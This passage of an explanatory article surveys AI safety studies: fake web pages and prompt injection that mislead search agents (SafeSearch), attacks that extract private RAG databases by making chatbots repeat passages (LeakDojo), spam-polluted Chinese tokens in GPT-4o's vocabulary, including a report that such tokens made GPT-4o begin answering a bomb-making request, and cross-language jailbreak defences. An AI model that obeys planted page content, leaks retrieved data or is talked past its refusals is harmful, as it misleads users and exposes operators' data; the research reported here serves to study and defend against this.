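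The 300 test cases cover five risks, with 60 cases each: advertising, bias, harmful advice, misinformation and prompt injection (instructions on the page for the agent to obey). Dong and colleagues tested 17 models in up to three agent designs. In the "search workflow", the software searches for the user's exact words and passes the results to the model. In "tool calling", the model decides what to search for and can search up to three times. The "deep research" design breaks the question into parts, searches for each and checks whether it needs more information. The table gives the attack success rate for the five models tested in all three designs.

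| Model | Search workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling had the lowest rate, 4.6%. Misinformation was the most dangerous of the five risks on average, while agents resisted prompt injection better.

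Deep research did better than tool calling for four of the five models, but mostly because it searched more. When Dong and colleagues forced GPT-4.1-mini to make nine searches in both designs, tool calling had the lower rate, 36.7% against 46.2%. The test also favours agents that keep searching, because the fake page appears only in the first set of results. On the real web, a false claim that has spread to several sites could turn up again in later searches.

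Adding a warning about unreliable websites to the agent's instructions made little difference. It worked better to have GPT-4.1-mini first remove the search results it considered unreliable, which caught 44% of the fake pages and cut the attack success rate by about half. So the model can recognise many bad pages when that is its only task, but still relies on them when it has to answer a question. Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap".

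A similar reminder to check what it already knew had noticeably helped ChatGPT in the Farm tests. Such a reminder is useful when the model already knows the answer, as with the question about Jonah. The false claims in SafeSearch are about events after the models' training data ends, so the models have little knowledge to check them against.

To find out why GPT-5-mini did so well, Dong and colleagues examined summaries of its reasoning from 842 runs. They report that the attack succeeded in 151 of the 178 runs whose summaries contained no reflection on the search results. This figure is probably a mistake, because it implies 274 successful attacks in total, whereas two other counts of the same 842 runs give 150. If two numbers in the table were swapped, the attack succeeded in only 27 of the 178 runs, a slightly lower rate than in the rest. A better clue is whether the model discussed the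 credibility of its sources. The attack succeeded in 15% of the runs where the model did and 35% of the runs where it didn't.

### What the simulation can show about real search agents

The judge seems reliable for its narrow task of checking an answer against a list of specific claims. Two authors labelled 200 answers, and the judge's labels matched one author's 96% of the time and the other's 98%. Five judge models gave similar attack success rates on another set of 500 answers, from 45.0% to 47.6%. Without the fake page, the judge marked fewer than 1% of answers unsafe on average, so the fake pages caused the failures. But the human labellers used the same checklists as the judge, so their agreement doesn't show that every answer marked unsafe would harm someone.

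The attack success rates are much weaker evidence of how often real users get bad answers, and Dong and colleagues say not to read them that way. In the simulation, a fake page always reaches the agent, while on the real web it would first have to rank high enough in the search results. The choice of test cases also raises the rates, because Dong and colleagues generated 2,590 cases and kept only some of those in which the fake page had misled an agent built on Qwen3-8B. Small differences between agents also mean little, since GPT-4.1-mini with tool calling scored 77.8% in the main test but 66.6% in a separate check.

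Other choices make the test easier for the agents, such as using only one fake page and placing it last. Placing it first raised the attack success rate for GPT-4.1-mini in the search workflow from 90.5% to 94.6%, and asking for a more persuasive page also made attacks more successful.

Dong and colleagues also studied the real web on a smaller scale. GPT-4.1 classified 4.3% of 8,933 highly ranked search results as probable content farms, which are sites that publish low-quality articles to attract visitors from search engines. In another test, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health with and without web search. Searching changed 46 answers, mostly towards accepting risky treatments. This shows that the problem exists outside the simulation, but a test of one small model can't establish how common it is in commercial products. SafeSearch excluded those products because outsiders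 can't insert a page into their search results.

The companies that make these products could run the test themselves. Dong and colleagues urge developers to "prioritize safety alongside performance" and put the cost of testing one agent at $8.53, most of it for reusable test cases and pages.

### Copying a private database

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages fetched from a database. The operator of a RAG system usually controls the database, so planting a false page is harder than on the open web. But a good database is expensive to build, and a competitor may try to copy it by asking the chatbot questions.

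In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared six published attacks of this kind on four English datasets: scientific, medical and financial texts and company emails. They tested six models on all four datasets and eight more on the medical texts. The first author, Maosen Zhang, is at Tsinghua. Two co-authors work at Ant International, a payments company that grew out of Ant Group's overseas business. The company also supported the study.

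The attacker can only send messages to the chatbot and read its answers. Each message has two parts. One makes the system fetch passages that the attacker hasn't seen yet, and the other tries to make the model repeat them word for word. LeakDojo measures the two separately and finds that their product is close to the total leakage:

share of passages leaked ≈ share fetched × share of messages that make the model repeat them

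As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker sends 200 messages and the system fetches five passages for each. The attacker could obtain at most 1,000 different passages. If many messages fetch the same passages, there may be only 600 different ones, or 60% of the maximum. If the model repeats the passages in response to half of the messages, the attacker gets about 60% × 50% = 30%, or 300 passages. An operator could halve the leak by halving either percentage.

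The product works as an estimate only if the two shares are largely independent, so that the model is about as likely to repeat new passages as ones the attacker already has. The measurements mostly fit this estimate. The most successful attack obtained 88.3% of the possible passages from the company emails when the model was Gemini 3 Flash, but only 6.8% when it was DeepSeek-V3. The system fetched similar shares in both cases (88.4% and 75.4%), but Gemini repeated passages in response to every message and DeepSeek in response to only 12%. For DeepSeek the product is 9%, somewhat above the actual 6.8%.

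DeepSeek-V3 is still not a safe choice, because a differently worded attack made it repeat passages in response to 97.3% of messages on the same emails. GPT-5.1 did so for only 4% of messages under that attack, but for 99% under the one that had mostly failed against DeepSeek-V3. An operator who tests a model against only one attack could therefore get a very misleading result.

Models that were better at following instructions also tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.578. This makes sense, because a request to repeat a passage is also an instruction. But the correlation explains only about a third of the variation, and it is based on a small number of models and their scores on the IFEval benchmark. According to another 2026 paper by Dong, Qiu and others on the archive's *Han Qiu* page, small changes to the wording of such instructions can lower a model's performance by up to 61.8%.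 IFEval scores are therefore only a rough measure of how well a model follows instructions.

RAG systems whose answers stayed closer to the retrieved passages leaked more. Summarising the passages before passing them to the model reduced the leakage but made the answers less faithful to the sources.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two defences on financial texts with DeepSeek-V3. Screening incoming messages with a second model cut leakage to below 1% for five of the six attacks, because their requests were easy to recognise. When the researchers disguised the requests as ordinary tasks, leakage rose to as much as 59.6% despite the screening. Adding a check that blocked answers that copied too much of the fetched text lowered the maximum to 30%.

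## Chinese-language training data, toxicity and safety across languages

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. Developers build this list before they train the model, usually with a method called byte-pair encoding.

The method starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text. A Chinese character takes up three bytes. The program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins the pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. For example, it may join two characters into 在线 ("online") and later join that with 观看 ("watch") to make 在线观看 ("watch online"). The program numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so common strings mostly have low ID numbers. Chinese has no spaces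 between words, so a whole phrase can become one token if it appears often enough.

An odd token is therefore a clue to the text used to build the vocabulary. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, but anyone can download its vocabularies. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024 with a new vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and some Chinese speakers soon noticed problems with it. The next day Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton University, posted the 100 longest Chinese tokens online. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three of them were common in everyday conversation. The others came from gambling and pornography, and the longest means "free Japanese porn video to watch".

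The likely source was spam that advertisers insert into unrelated websites so that search engines will show it. For example, Google had indexed a page on the US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese porn site, whose name appeared in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens. Unlike a backdoor, this pollution was probably accidental, since the spammers were trying to fool search engines.

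It can still affect safety. Zhengyang Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that putting such tokens in a prompt made GPT-4o start answering a request for bomb-making instructions. A second safety mechanism blocked the answer before it was complete.

### Finding polluted tokens

Cai's list showed that the problem existed, but not how large it was or whether other models had it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to answer both questions in *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025). Qiu is the paper's last and corresponding author.

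They call a Chinese token polluted if it stands for "undesirable, uncommon, or useless content" by the standards of mainstream Chinese. They sort these tokens into five categories: adult content, online gambling, unofficial online games, online video, and anomalous phrases such as "leave something for the master". The definition is broad enough to include "watch online" as well as outright pornography.

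Six undergraduates and six experts with doctorates in fields from philosophy to computer science labelled the tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Some tokens look harmless, such as 青青草 ("green grass"), which is also the name of a pornographic app. When the labellers were unsure, they searched Google for the exact phrase and counted it as pornography or gambling if at least three of the first five results were.

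Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4-32B, a Chinese language model, on these labels to build PoCDetect, a detector for checking other vocabularies. It classifies each token using the token itself and ten Google results for it. They compared nine vocabularies, used by 23 models in total. The table covers tokens of more than two Chinese characters.

| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens | Pornography or gambling |
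|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | 773 | 46.6% | 678 |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% | 8 |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00% | 14 |
| GLM4 | 19 | 0.25% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 0.17% | 6 |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.77% | 2 |
| Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2 | 6 | 5.77% | 2 |
| Gemma 1, 2 | 1 | 0.08% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0% | 0 |

By these counts, about 41% of GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens concern pornography or gambling. The abstract gives a much lower figure, "more than 23%", which probably comes from the detector's training data. That dataset also includes two-character tokens. Of all 3,920 tokens in it, 23.3% fall into one of the five categories and 20.4% concern pornography or gambling.

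The gap between OpenAI's newer vocabulary and the others is probably larger than the table shows, because the detector also flagged harmless phrases. The tokens that Zhang and colleagues list from GLM4's vocabulary include the names of two popular official games, *Honor of Kings* and *League of Legends*, and a recipe phrase about heating oil in a pan. The only token it flagged in Gemma's vocabulary means "of game". The high percentages for Llama and MiniCPM come from vocabularies with only about 100 long Chinese tokens.

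### From a token's number to the training data

Zhang and colleagues then tried to work out how common the spam was in OpenAI's data. They started from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank: the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and so on. They trained tokenizers on open collections of text, where they could count every token, and compared each token's frequency with its ID number. On logarithmic scales, the points form a band that slopes downwards, and a line through it has the form

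F(i) = eᵃ · iᵇ

Here F(i) is the frequency of token number i, and a and b come from the data. If b were −1, for example, token 100,000 would be half as frequent as token 50,000. They fitted one line through the middle of the band to get a single estimate, and two along its edges to get a range.

To test the method, they mixed the same selection of Chinese web pages into four collections, including the Pile and C4, and checked whether lines fitted on one collection worked for the others. For three of the collections, at least 96% of the true frequencies fell within the predicted range, but for the fourth, Dolma, only 60% to 69% did when the lines came from another collection. The test is fairly lenient because the range is wide enough to contain nearly all tokens in the collection it comes from.

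A harder test used mC4, the multilingual version of C4. Using the middle line, the method estimated that 3.13% of mC4's Chinese text was polluted. The true share was 2.14%, so the estimate was the right order of magnitude but about 46% too high. The method was less accurate for the separate categories, and estimates for a single token are presumably even harder.

The paper's best-known estimate is of this last kind. It concerns a Japanese pornographic actress whose Chinese name is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary, near the end of the list. Zhang and colleagues chose her because three fragments of the name are also tokens, giving them four ID numbers to compare. From the first number they estimated that the name makes up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They then measured the name's share of the text on web pages that mention her. Their result implies about 0.017%, and dividing the first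 percentage by the second gives 0.5%, their estimate for the share of such pages in the data.

As a check, the researchers added pages about the actress to the Pile until those pages made up 0.5% of the mixture, then trained a new tokenizer on it. The name became token 181,497, close to its position in OpenAI's list, and its fragments were also close to their positions there. Shares clearly above or below 0.5% matched OpenAI's list less closely.

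Anyone can check the tokens and their ID numbers, but the 0.5% is an inference. It assumes that tokens become less frequent as their ID numbers rise in OpenAI's text, much as they do in the open collections. The successful check on the Pile can't confirm this, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar its text is to the Pile. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot verify the estimate.

It's also unclear what the 0.5% is a share of. The formula compares the name only with other Chinese text, and in the paper's introduction the figure is likewise a share of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. But in the abstract it is a share of all the training data, and the check used a mostly English mixture. If Chinese made up 4% of OpenAI's data, for example, 0.5% of the Chinese part would be only 0.02% of the total.

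The most questionable assumption is that OpenAI used the same text for the tokenizer and the model. Sander Land, an engineer at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told MIT Technology Review that companies usually build the tokenizer early and may filter out spam only afterwards, before or during model training. In that case, GPT-4o's vocabulary would still contain the spam phrases, but they would rarely appear in the model's training data.

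Zhang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o partly support this. It correctly repeated 96.0% of the normal Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. It correctly explained 88.0% of the normal tokens and 43.7% of the polluted ones, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. A token reaches the model as a single number, so the model can learn its meaning only from training. GPT-4o must therefore have seen some of the polluted tokens in training, but probably saw others rarely or never. GPT-4 Turbo repeated all of the same phrases, which its older vocabulary splits into shorter, more familiar pieces.

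Zhang and colleagues instead think the spam was common in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, but absent from the later stages, so the model lost some of its ability to handle these tokens. They cite a Chinese news page in mC4 with 67 copies of the name of one gambling game at its top and bottom. But one page from a public dataset can't show what OpenAI trained its model on, and the poor results on repetition fit Land's explanation at least as well.

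### News coverage and newer models

In September 2025 several Chinese news sites ran headlines repeating the paper's claim that the actress's name appears 2.6 times more often in GPT-4o's training data than 您好, a polite "hello". The paper's own formula doesn't support this. The two tokens have almost the same ID number (185,946 and 188,633), so their estimated frequencies must also be almost the same. The formula then multiplies each frequency by the token's length, which is five characters for the name and two for the greeting. The name may therefore take up about 2.6 times as much text, but it doesn't appear 2.6 times as often. The comparison didn't include the more casual greeting 你好.

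The same articles led to an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The entry's title, *Chinese AI Language Models Polluted by Inappropriate Internet Content, Study Finds*, is wrong, since the vocabulary with by far the most polluted tokens belongs to an American company. The monitor uses AI to write its summaries and classifications, and the OECD warns that they are not its official views. The monitor classed the story as a hazard, meaning possible future harm, but the reason given is how AI changes the way people use language, which is the subject of an unrelated article in the same entry. It classed one copy of the article about GPT-4o as an incident, meaning harm already done, and other copies as hazards. The AI Incident Database's entry on the May 2024 discovery, *GPT-4o's Chinese Tokens Reportedly Compromised by Spam and Pornography*, is more accurate, since it names GPT-4o and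 credits Cai.

OpenAI kept the vocabulary for later models, including GPT-5 and the open gpt-oss models, as Zhang and colleagues note in a footnote dated August 2025. *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting porn and gambling ads in titles?"), a 2026 article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that in late January 2026 developers noticed fragments of Chinese gambling ads in the output of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, when it ran GPT-5.3 on long tasks. By mid-August, similar fragments were appearing in the titles ChatGPT gives to ordinary users' conversations.

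OpenAI's support staff wrote on 25 July that the company knew about the problem and expected future model updates to fix it. The writers at 爱范儿 trace it to the vocabulary of 2024, but they call this a preliminary judgement and suggest other causes for some of the strange titles. A polluted vocabulary explains why a model can produce a whole gambling slogan in one step, but not why it picks that token in the middle of a coding task.

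Raw Chinese web text still has to be cleaned before it can be used for a new vocabulary. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) examines 11 samples of Chinese text using the same five categories. The polluted tokens it lists include Macau lottery tips and the names of pornographic sites.

### Disguised insults, new slang and French comments

A phrase like "green grass" is hard to classify because its meaning depends on how people use it online. Moderators of Chinese websites have the same problem with insults. Many Chinese characters sound or look alike, so a user can replace a forbidden character with a harmless one and rely on readers to understand. A famous example is 草泥马 ("grass mud horse"), which sounds almost like an obscene insult.

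*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) sorts such disguises into three strategies and eight methods. According to its abstract on the archive's *Han Qiu* page, the researchers tested nine leading models from the United States and China and found them worse at recognising toxic text when it was disguised. Qiu is again the last author.

The obvious remedy is to show a model disguised examples, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, but a small number of examples could make models "overcorrect" and label many normal sentences as toxic. Perhaps they learn to treat any unusual character as a warning sign. Such mistakes matter because most comments are harmless. If 100 out of 10,000 comments are toxic and a filter wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it would remove 495 harmless comments, almost five for every toxic one.

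New slang is harder still, because meanings that arose after a model was trained aren't in its training data. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 田园女 ("country girl"), which is now used to insult feminists. The researchers compiled a lexicon of such words and built SeTox, a system that searches the web for a term and gives the results to the model before it classifies the text. With SeTox, a model with 3 billion parameters did better than much larger recent ones. PoCDetect uses Google results in much the same way. Searching won't help either system much if a term is too new for people to have written about it.

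Minlie Huang, a Tsinghua computer scientist who works on dialogue systems and the safety of language models, is the last author on the SeTox paper, and Qiu is the ninth of ten. Huang co-wrote seven of the fifteen papers on the *Han Qiu* page, including the studies of polluted tokens and disguised insults, on which Huang is a middle author.

*ToxiFrench* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists Qiu fourth of five authors. The last author, Jialiang Lu, a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also co-wrote the study of disguised insults. The paper introduces a dataset of 53,622 French online comments. A language model labelled the comments it could classify with confidence, so people had to label only 10% by hand. The researchers set aside 1,388 comments, balanced between toxic and harmless, to compare models.

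Small models often did better on this task than large ones. The researchers fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to reason step by step before giving a verdict. During training they gradually put more weight on the verdict, so that a plausible explanation couldn't make up for a wrong answer. This raised the model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and harmless comments, by 10%, and it outperformed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. But it had an advantage over those two general models because it was trained on comments from the same dataset.

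Language models also write toxic text themselves. *Walking in Others' Shoes* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), with Qiu as last author, describes a way to reduce this by asking a model to imagine how different people would see its answer and then revise it. The method lowered toxicity by up to 89% and bias by up to 73%. Because it changes only the prompt, it also works on commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

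### Safety training in the middle layers

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but mostly with examples in English and a few other widely used languages. A model that refuses a request in English may therefore answer it in a language with little text online. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), short for "Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment", addresses this problem. Qiu is the second to last of its twelve authors, and Huang is the last.

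A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the text into a new set of numbers. Yang and colleagues compared these numbers across languages. In some middle layers, which they call the "semantic bottleneck", the numbers depend mainly on a sentence's meaning and much less on its language. For example, a question about making poison should produce similar numbers there in English and Swahili, while an English question about making soup should produce numbers different from both.

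So the model can often understand a dangerous request in a less common language, but its safety training doesn't take effect because that training is tied too closely to the wording of the languages it used. LASA ties the safety training to the model's middle layers instead, so a refusal learned in one language should carry over to others without new examples for each.

According to the abstract on the *Han Qiu* page, the average attack success rate across languages fell from 24.7% to 2.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and stayed between 3% and 4% on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The improvement for Llama is large, but a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so the figure is useful only alongside a test of whether the model still answers harmless questions. The method can't help with a language that the model barely understands,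 because the middle layers have to recognise the request before the safety training can work. It also changes the model itself, so users of a commercial chatbot would have to wait for the company to adopt it.
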